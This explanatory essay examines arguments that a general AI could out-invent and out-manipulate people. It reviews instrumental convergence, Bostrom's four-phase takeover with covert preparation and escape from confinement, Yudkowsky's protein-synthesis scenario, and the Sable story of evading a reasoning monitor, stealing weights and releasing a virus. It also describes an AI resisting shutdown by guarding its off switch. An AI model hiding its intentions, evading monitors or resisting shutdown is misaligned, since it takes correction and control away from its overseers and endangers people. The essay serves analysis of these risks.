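# Could a general AI learn to invent technologies and manipulate people in pursuit of its goals?

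## What the claim says and where it came from

A long-standing argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that a capable system with a goal could gain power over people by inventing technologies they lack and by getting them to do what it wants. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a textbook on AI, gave a short version of it in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. In *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), published while a Hollywood film about machine intelligence was in cinemas, they warned readers against dismissing the subject as science fiction. They wrote that one could imagine AI "out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders", outsmarting financial markets and developing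 weapons that humans cannot understand.

They gave two reasons for taking this seriously. No law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they credited to the statistician I. J. Good. These reasons bear on whether such a machine could exist, but they don't explain why it would act against people or why its abilities would be enough for it to succeed. The four wrote only that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it.

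Spelled out, the claim has three parts:

1. A general AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do rather than one narrow task, could gain these abilities.
2. It would use them for its own goals.
3. The abilities would be enough to change the world against human wishes.

Each part of the claim could be false while the others are true. An AI could be better at inventing than any person and still do only what its users ask. It could pursue its own goals but lie too badly to fool anyone. Or it could have both the skills and the goals and still fail, because factories take years to build and banks require signatures.

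To support the third part, advocates often point to technology. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking imagined a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field) as far above people as people are above ants. Whoever had it could develop technologies that are hard to picture now, and would "in principle, probably" hold a decisive advantage over everyone else. The holder could be a person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, distinguishes AI takeover, in which AI is misaligned (its aims conflict with human ones) and strong enough to overpower humanity, from takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence. Only the first requires an AI with goals of its own. The word "takeover", used alone, means the first kind, in which AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse.

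The first two parts need different kinds of evidence. A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. A system can have a capability without the propensity to use it, just as most locksmiths can open their neighbours' doors but few do. Researchers measure a capability by asking the system to do its best. To measure a propensity, they have to give it some other task and watch what it does, which is harder because the behaviour may be rare and the system may act differently under observation.

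*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since being destroyed would stop it from reaching its goal. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The second part of the claim would also be hard to refute, because an AI hiding such goals could behave as well as one without them.

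### Goals, and the means to them

An AI can have goals in the sense this argument needs without having feelings. An agent, in this field, is an AI system that takes a series of actions on its own to reach a goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in Memphis the year before. His definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether the machine ran on neural networks or theorem provers.

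Economists have an exact version. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. For each action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total, which is the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the outcomes *o*.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied this to a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. He gave no figures, but suppose the robot would win 1,000 games if left running, and there is a 50% chance that its owner unplugs it before it wins any. Its expected total is 500 wins. If guarding the plug cuts that chance to 10%, the total rises to 900, so the robot guards the plug. It does so without any fear of death, and nothing in its utility function counts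 against hurting the owner. By the same arithmetic, the robot gains from more computing power and from more money for chess books and tutors, which is how Omohundro got from a harmless-looking goal to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the self-protection argument, while some adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a calmer objection, that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined.

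Money and computing power are instrumental goals for the robot, meaning that it seeks them because they help with almost any final goal. People often have instrumental goals too. If one villager wants to restore the church organ and another wants it ripped out, both should start by raising money and making friends on the parish council.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, which he called instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate aims would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such aims: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. The list includes invention, under better technology, but doesn't name persuasion, which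 comes in as a way of getting the other things. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get resources that others hold. On the positive side, he added, it would also develop new methods for using the resources it had, such as solar and fusion energy.

Bostrom attached conditions to his claims. New technology is worth seeking only if its benefits outweigh the effort of obtaining it, learning to use it and integrating it with technology already in use. His boldest predictions, including the unlimited acquisition of resources by self-copying spacecraft, concern a "singleton", which here means a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or that competes with others of similar strength, may find that gathering more is not worthwhile. This leaves something of a gap in the argument, because the claim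 is about how an AI would gain power, but the reasons to seek power are clearest for an AI that already has it. Bostrom partly filled this gap by arguing that an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would put a very high value on improving its own mind.

Omohundro argued that real systems would come to resemble the calculating robot, because any other kind of agent can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to move between them without ending up anywhere it likes better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that can't be exploited in this way behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro expected competitors to push AI systems in that direction, and expected self-improving systems to go further by looking for their own inconsistencies before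 anyone exploited them. Bostrom was less convinced. He argued that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it meets no clever bookmakers or declines to bet, and that it saves the effort of making its preferences consistent. Bostrom's argument seems stronger. The perfect maximiser is a limiting case, and we have to study a given system to find out how close it comes.

The word "drives" can also mislead. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses it for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word suggested an urge like those people feel. Most people file a tax return because failing to do so would get in the way of much else they want, but people don't usually call that a drive. The "unless" clause in Omohundro's definition matters more than the word "drives", because developers can try to train a system not to grab resources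 or deceive people. The second part of the claim then depends on how well that training worked.

### Three ways to come by an ability

There are three ways an AI could gain the ability to invent or persuade. The first is training, in which developers adjust a system's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A language model trained on millions of sales letters, sermons and chemistry papers may be able to write a good appeal or suggest a useful molecule, even if nobody set out to teach it either skill.

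A general AI may also learn while doing a task. For example, an agent raising money for a charity could send out ten versions of a letter, see which one brings in donations, and use that to write the next batch. It would get better at the task within a week, without further training.

The last way is for the AI to improve itself, or to build a tool that has the ability it lacks, such as a program that simulates chemical reactions or a second AI trained for the job. Omohundro thought self-improvement was nearly impossible to block. He argued that if developers deny a system access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it might build separate agents to do the forbidden computing, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify the new layer.

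The route matters because developers can test for an ability that comes with training before they release the system. An ability that an agent picks up during a task appears after those tests, and how fast it grows depends on how quickly feedback arrives, which can take days for donations and years for a drug trial. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing pressures on the speed of self-improvement. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first, so the returns may shrink. They acknowledged that the balance was hard to estimate but still expected fast progress, partly because they thought software was holding AI back. Once somebody had the right program, there might be plenty of spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. They made this forecast in 2010, without a self-improving system to measure.

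### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication. Manipulation is an unfair form of persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in how they reason or feel. A doctor who convinces a patient to have an operation by going through the survival figures is persuading without manipulating, but an estate agent who persuades a buyer by inventing a rival is also manipulating them.

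Some writers treat persuasion and manipulation as mutually exclusive and keep "persuasion" for honest appeals to reason. By that definition, the estate agent has persuaded nobody. The definition affects how to read the evidence. Under the broad definition, an experiment in which an AI changes people's minds demonstrates persuasion but doesn't show whether the AI manipulated anyone. To find out, someone has to check whether what the AI wrote was true and what in the message moved people.

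Social engineering is a form of manipulation that involves tricking or pressuring people into granting access or approval they should refuse. It can take much less work than swaying public opinion, since manipulating one administrator with the right password may be enough. An AI could also get people to do things without manipulating them. Omohundro's list includes trade as well as manipulation, and an AI with money could hire people.

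### Sixty years of the argument

The idea that AI could invent technologies goes back to Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In a passage that the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building this machine early, and that it would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The social half of the claim is prominent in Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the chapter Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive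 and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of chess and abstract mathematics, when social skills also "reside in the brain, not the liver", and argued that an AI might be superhumanly persuasive. He also sketched how an AI might build its own technology. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "cognitive superpowers" for strategically important skills in which an AI far exceeds the rest of civilisation, and the online guide *Superintelligence 8* goes through the chapter on them. Good had seen the machine as necessary for human survival, but by 2025 the argument had become a warning that it would threaten survival. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in that book that humans will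 by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. The review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, reports that they expect this to end life on Earth. On Clearer Thinking, Soares limited the prediction to superhuman AI built soon, with anything remotely like modern methods and the present understanding of how AI works.

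## The case that superhuman intelligence would bring both abilities

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that humans dominate other animals because human brains have a slightly expanded set of faculties. These faculties let people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology build up over generations. The results include hydrogen bombs, factory farms and an international peace movement. If a small mental advantage led to all this, Bostrom argued, a superintelligence with a much larger one could be extremely powerful. It could gather knowledge and invent technologies faster than people do, and make better plans.

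Bostrom's essay *Superintelligence* (2009) calls human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a web page about his later book of the same title, compares people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains, people could end up in the same position. Yudkowsky argued that guns and money are themselves products of human intelligence, in reply to anyone who thinks intelligence is no match for them.

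### Elephants and mice

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that more intelligence does not necessarily bring more power. He pointed out that brains grew more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had said that a superintelligence might stand to a person as a person stands to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the relationship were more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't control the mouse.

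The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who later became prominent in warning about AI, raised a similar doubt. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes him suggesting that the difficulty of thinking might grow exponentially until it forms a kind of wall. Such a wall could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent, and AI might run into it too. If it did, computers would end up about as clever as people, but with quicker access to knowledge.

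The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Davis in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI argued that an AI wouldn't need unlimited power to defeat people, just as people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. It also argued that the gap between machines and people could be much larger than any gap between mammals. Light travels more than a million times faster than a nerve signal, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A group of AI scientists whose only advantage was being a million times faster could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

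Davis had anticipated the point about speed, writing that all running faster does "is to save you time", since a slower machine can do the same work if its owner waits. A forum post, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, answers with the example of a company whose staff take a potion and work ten times faster. The post suggests the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought some. That exception is important because being faster gives power over others only until they become as fast.

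Speed also can't replace every other ability. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight. MIRI conceded that if a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking.

The same forum post accuses Davis of confusing intelligence with brain size. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Gods compete by breeding species, and the whale-god objects that the early humans don't have the largest brains. The human-god replies that design matters as well as size. This answers the elephant example, but it makes the argument harder to apply to machines. If power comes only with the right design, a bigger model or a higher test score doesn't show that an AI has that power.

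There is also some doubt about which faculty made humans so capable. In *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace asked why general intelligence should get the credit rather than improvements in storing and communicating information. One reader replied that human capabilities had grown enormously over the past 20,000 years with no matching change in the brain. On that view, most human power comes from accumulated culture, and a clever person without it would achieve little. Unlike an elephant, however, an AI can train on human writing and so start with much of that culture.

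Davis's objection seems right about the history. One species became dominant and many species with large brains didn't, so we can't infer from the human case that every gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. The argument that a superintelligence would be powerful has to rest on specific advantages of machines, such as speed, ease of copying and access to what people have written.

### Six superpowers

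Bostrom didn't think a single score could measure what a superintelligence could do. Even if we knew that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we wouldn't know whether it could do anything except solve IQ tests. So he listed six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking power, each with its own cognitive superpower.

| Superpower | Skills involved | What an AI could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Greater intelligence |
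| Strategising | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology, rhetoric | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, escape, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technology | Weapons, surveillance, space travel |
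| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Money to buy hardware, services and influence |

Invention and persuasion are both on the list, as technology research and social manipulation. An AI wouldn't need to start with either. If it were very good at improving AI, it could build whatever other skills it lacked, including empathy and political sense. Bostrom thought an AI in its early stages might well resemble the stereotype of a nerd, strong in mathematics and programming and weak with people. He saw no reason to expect that to last, since the AI could use its programming skill to fix the weakness.

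An AI could also gain abilities it lacks by getting people to help. An AI with superhuman strategic skill but no talent for programming could make itself the system that human researchers most wanted to improve. One skilled at persuasion could recruit those researchers directly. An AI could also raise money for computers and staff by hacking, doing paid work, or, if it knew enough about business, selling new technology.

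These examples make the transfer of skills from one field to another look more certain than it is. In its reply to Davis, MIRI left open whether an AI that kept getting better at programming would also get better at physics and psychology, or lag far behind in them. Bostrom allowed that a specialised engineering AI might be brilliant at designing molecular machines and hopeless at everything else, but added that it might need a wide range of abilities just to understand what its users wanted, cope with unexpected faults and get hold of materials.

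Davis saw an AI's social skills as a reason for hope. A master manipulator has to know what people consider moral, since people are wary of anyone who seems to have no morals. If an AI understands morality that well, he wrote, it's hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow morality. MIRI answered that a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Confidence tricksters do this, so Davis's point gives no assurance that a socially skilled AI would act morally.

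A superpower is relative to everyone else's skill, so an AI could lose one if other people's AIs caught up, even if its own abilities stayed the same. This matters more for persuasion than for some kinds of invention, because a trick may stop working once its targets have an equally capable AI to warn them, while a better solar panel design works regardless of how capable others are.

### Bostrom's four phases

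Bostrom then described how an AI might use these skills to take control. He set aside the question of why it would want to, and supposed that it had no rivals of similar ability. His scenario runs as follows:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", which can improve its own intelligence. At first its programmers do most of the work, and its share grows as it becomes more capable.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI. Its intelligence then rises quickly, and it acquires any superpowers it lacked.
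3. **Covert preparation.** The AI works out a long-term plan and hides its intentions so that nobody shuts it down. If its programmers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks its way out or finds a security flaw.
4. **Overt implementation.** The AI has become strong enough to stop hiding. It carries out the plan, perhaps beginning with a strike that kills the people who could oppose it.

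Much depends on how fast the AI improves itself. Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as effort divided by difficulty:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* ("optimization power") is the effort going into improving it, and *R* ("recalcitrance") is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work itself, *O* rises with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. But if *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. The equation doesn't determine which will happen. Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations, and Brundage reports that Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress faster.

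The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. In another passage that Brundage quotes, he described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". If he is right, advances would come from many groups at once. The AI in Bostrom's scenario would then face rivals nearly as capable as itself, which would make the last two phases much harder.

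An AI would use persuasion during the covert phase. Davis proposed building an off switch into the machine where the AI couldn't reach it, such as a device to cut the power or even a small grenade. The forum post that answered him lists ways an AI could get around this, such as behaving well until it has found the switch, or until so much depends on the AI that nobody dares to use the switch. In a few early role-played tests, a person posing as an AI persuaded a human guard to let it out of confinement.

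One might still doubt that an AI with so strong an advantage would use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike. Bostrom gave several reasons why people hold back. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them can later throw out the other twenty-five. And a nuclear war would have done terrible harm even to the winner.

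Bostrom argued that none of this would necessarily restrain an AI. It might value each additional resource as much as the last, it might be a single agent with no accomplices to fear, and better technology could make a takeover easy. He imagined a state so far ahead technologically that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade them to disarm through a very well-designed advertising campaign. However, these arguments depend on what the AI is like, and its developers would have some influence over that.

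### Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario

Bostrom's phases don't specify how a computer program would get physical tools. Yudkowsky had sketched an answer in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. Waiting for people to carry out physical tasks would be extremely slow for such an AI, so it would look for what he called rapid infrastructure, a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale.

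In the story, the AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs. It sends its designs to an online laboratory that makes proteins to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone it finds on the internet to receive the deliveries and combine them. The result is a crude molecular machine that takes instructions and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. This ends in molecular nanotechnology, proposed machinery that builds objects by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take a week once the AI could solve the folding problem, which for the AI would be about 19,000 years of thinking time.

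Nearly everything in the story depends on invention. The AI needs persuasion at only one point, and it doesn't have to be very good at it, because it can search the whole internet for one person who is greedy, frightened or gullible enough to be persuaded. Yudkowsky said openly that he had made the story up, and that a smarter mind would think of something better. He wanted to convey the method. A hacker can combine several minor flaws to get full control of a computer, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to combine minor physical abilities in the same way, trying another path whenever one was blocked.

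Some of his own readers were unconvinced. The forum post *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI") complains that talk of solving protein folding and building with atoms glosses over the physics. The 2008 version does cover the step from a crude protein machine to general nanotechnology in one sentence.

### What happened when an AI predicted protein structures

Part of the story has since come true. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. For half a century, biologists had no reliable way to work out the shape from the chain. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program that the AI company DeepMind had trained for this one task, predicted many of the shapes in an international blind test about as accurately as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

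Nanotechnology didn't follow within a week, and it still hasn't after six years. Mail-order laboratories and people willing to mix things were available throughout, so protein folding can't have been the main obstacle. If it had been, human scientists with AlphaFold should have got at least part of the way to nanotechnology by now, even at human speed. The story's timetable looks much too short, because most of the work remained after protein folding was solved.

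Yudkowsky's AI had to design a protein for a particular job, which is harder than predicting the shape of a known protein. Researchers now have AI tools for design too, but those haven't led to nanotechnology either. *For FAI*'s objection about missing physics has held up fairly well.

The essay *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* raises a weaker objection, that evolution's success with proteins doesn't show that the folding problem is easy in general. Evolution had billions of years and kept only the chains that happened to fold. In standard mathematical models the general problem is "NP-hard", which means roughly that no known method solves every case without the time required growing extremely fast as the chains get longer. But a designer doesn't need to solve every case. It can stick to chains that fold predictably, and AlphaFold succeeded by learning from the kinds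 that evolution had already kept.

None of this settles what a general agent could do. AlphaFold has no goals, doesn't order supplies, and can't notice that a design has failed and try another. It is much closer to Bostrom's specialised engineering AI than to the agent in Yudkowsky's story, which was also supposed to do the planning, purchasing and troubleshooting. Human scientists do those things now, but very few of them are trying to build self-copying molecular machines, so the absence of such machines is weaker evidence that they can't be built than it might seem.

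Yudkowsky kept the scenario after AlphaFold. In a 2022 essay, he gave a version in which the first machines build tiny diamond-like "bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a review of research on such machines, notes that he called this a "lower bound" on what a superintelligence could do. AlphaFold's success doesn't settle whether the scenario is physically feasible, which is a question for chemistry and experiments.

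### The 2025 version

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a longer story about an AI called Sable. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, a company discovers a technique that makes Sable smarter the more chips it runs on, and sets it to work on hard mathematics problems using every chip the company has. The company has told Sable not to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors its reasoning for signs that it is trying to. Sable drifts into an unfamiliar way of expressing its thoughts, which the smaller AI fails to catch, and concludes that escaping and improving itself would both be useful. It then finds a way to pass these aims on to the weaker version that the company releases to the public.

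Copies of the public version find each other and begin to plot. Some steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers to run a large, unmonitored Sable. So far the story has involved hacking and some invention within computer science.

Sable next needs people, so it recruits users who believe it is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. It uses social engineering and more hacking to keep its old company building stronger Sables, while it quietly sabotages the competition. It also acquires robot factories and laboratories for biological weapons.

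The turning point requires both invention and manipulation. Sable designs and releases a virus that seems to cause a light cold at most, but gives each victim several cancers a month later. Sable gains control only through people's response. Influenced by chatbots, they give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and they put barely monitored AI to work across the economy to make up for lost output.

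Sable doesn't kill everyone at this stage because it still needs people to keep the power on. It also holds back from making itself fully superintelligent, because it isn't sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. Its makers had the same problem with Sable, and the problem casts some doubt on Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could act as one agent with no accomplices to fear. Eventually Sable solves the problem and becomes superintelligent. It stops needing people once it has enough factories and robots or has invented nanotechnology. Then it kills them, or they die as a side effect of its industry, for example when waste heat boils the oceans.

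This story relies much less on nanotechnology than the 2008 story did, and much more on people. Nanotechnology is now one of two possible endings. Yudkowsky's earlier AI needed one person for an afternoon, whereas Sable needs admirers, company employees and governments to keep trusting it over a long period while things get worse.

Alexander likes the book but not this part. He says the technique for making Sable smarter appears from nowhere and conveniently produces the sudden jump in ability that the authors expect and more moderate critics don't. He also thinks the hacking and the virus are unnecessary, because businesses would put AI in charge of much of the economy anyway to make money. If he is right, an AI might take control with less invention and manipulation than Sable uses. The danger would then depend more on the AI's goals than on extraordinary skills.

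The book gives a real example of an AI attracting resources. According to AI Frontiers, a language model with its own account on the social network X asked its audience for money to hire a server, and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations. This shows that people will give an AI money if it asks, but not that the AI deceived them or could have spent the money on anything its audience opposed.

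### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know what strategy it would use or what technologies it would invent. They distinguish "easy calls", such as who wins, from "hard calls", such as the exact course of events, and use chess to explain the difference. Everyone can predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat a human champion, but nobody can say which moves it will play, because anyone who could would be as good at chess as Stockfish.

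This is a good answer to people who won't worry about AI until they see a detailed takeover plan. Failing to think of a plan is weak evidence that none exists, and finding flaws in Sable's plan doesn't refute the general claim. But this answer also leaves the claim with less support than a detailed story seems to give it, and some reviewers complain that nothing could count against the claim in this form.

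For the prediction to work in chess, several things have to be true, starting with a record of results. Chess players have Elo ratings, which their past games determine, and the ratings give a forecast. A player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The forecast needs no knowledge of the moves because it rests on thousands of earlier games of the same kind. Nobody has a rating for taking over the world. Bostrom wrote that Elo ratings, like IQ scores, aren't useful for a superintelligence, because they don't tell us what it could achieve outside the test.

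The game also has to leave enough room for skill. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because correct play by both sides ends in a draw. Chess is deep enough for a stronger player to keep finding better moves, and a program can explore it entirely by calculation because the rules are complete and never change. Parts of the real world may be like chess, and finding flaws in software probably is. Other parts may be closer to noughts and crosses, or may depend on facts that nobody can learn without running an experiment. The book takes up that last possibility. Its online supplement, *We'd Lose*, lists as one of the chapter's questions whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

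Finally, the two sides have to start from roughly equal positions. Stockfish begins with the same sixteen pieces as its opponent. If it had to play without its queen and a rook, a grandmaster would normally beat it, even though Stockfish would still be the much better player. A new superintelligence would have no hands and no legal right to own anything, and it would run in data centres that people can switch off. Most of the Sable story is about how an AI might overcome these disadvantages.

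## The case that many human-level AIs would be enough

The AIs in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios win because they are far cleverer than anyone else. Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs could also win by numbers. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to Clearer Thinking, now works on the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AIs no more capable than people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if enough of them tried, leaving aside why they would try. He compared them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He wrote that anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about a large population of AIs.

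### Counting the copies

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky worked out how many from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing such a system would need. He assumed an AI that arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second:

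10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

The training hardware could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and they could find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thought this could quickly bring their number into the billions.

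The sum gives a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. Hardware that took a year to perform 10^30 operations could run 317 million copies at a time. Hardware that did the same work in four months would be three times as fast and could run about 950 million.

In the comments on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader and one of its writers agreed on a forecast of about 10^28 operations for the largest models of late 2026. That would be enough to run 3.2 million copies for a year if each copy needed as much computation as Karnofsky assumed. This is roughly one and a half times the size of the US armed forces with their reserves. His assumption was on the low side, at a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate, the number falls to about 320,000, closer to the staff of one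 very large company.

The earlier human-level AI arrives, and the less computing it takes to train, the fewer copies there are at first. Three million skilled workers would be a formidable organisation, but they wouldn't outnumber humanity. If human-level AI came from a model of this size, Karnofsky's argument would depend on how fast the number of copies grew afterwards, which is much harder to calculate.

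### What such a population could invent

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that "a vast population of superhuman AI agents" will probably invent things radically faster than people could. A year or two into this process, she expects molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI objects that such forecasts rarely include estimates of how hard each technology is to develop.

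Her agents are superhuman, whereas Karnofsky's are not. AI research connects the two arguments, since a large population of human-level AIs could work on producing better ones. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defined "parity" in a field as the point when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. At parity in AI research, she wrote, there would effectively be millions of researchers. In April 2026 she thought AI hadn't yet reached an earlier milestone, "adequacy", at which AIs can make any progress by themselves. She expected, but wasn't certain, that the AIs would get stuck within weeks if every human researcher stopped work.

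In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. She described this as 10,000 years of progress instead of 25, which would average 400 times the usual pace.

She thinks this is possible because economic growth has sped up before. According to a summary of the interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, growth was about 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and is about 2% now. An economy doubles in roughly 700 years at the first rate and 35 years at the second. People who hold the faster view explain the change by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology then fed more people. AI could restart the loop and run it much faster, because a new copy needs a chip and some electricity, while a new scientist needs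 about 25 years of food and schooling.

People who expect slower change reply that electricity, radio, computers and the internet all arrived in the past 150 years without pushing growth above 2%. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a single invention to speed everything up, but it is less convincing against AI that can do research, because none of those inventions could increase the number of researchers.

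The historical comparison has a different weakness. When the human population grew, it gained physical workers as well as thinkers, and most people spent their lives farming, building and making things. Adding AIs would increase the number of thinkers but not the capacity for physical work. The AIs would also resemble each other, so a million copies may fail to solve a problem that one copy can't. To account for the physical side, Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposed measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work. She suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon, but aren't worried about it, think that number would be low.

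### From human hands to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* examines how a population of AIs could get physical tools. It predicts that AI will automate thinking first and physical work later, because intellectual tasks are less varied, leave more records for an AI to learn from, and avoid the complications of the physical world. Physical growth would also be slower once it began, since millions of copies of a trained AI can start at once, while millions of humanoid robots would take years to build. The paper divides this physical growth into three stages.

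In the first, AI directs human workers. They wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI watches what they do and advises each of them. Forethought estimates that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. If AI brought everyone up to the level of the best, and people who had lost office jobs doubled the manual workforce, physical output might rise about tenfold. That looks optimistic for whole industries, since some firms do well because of a good location or loyal customers, which advice can't supply.

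In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates the speed in two ways:

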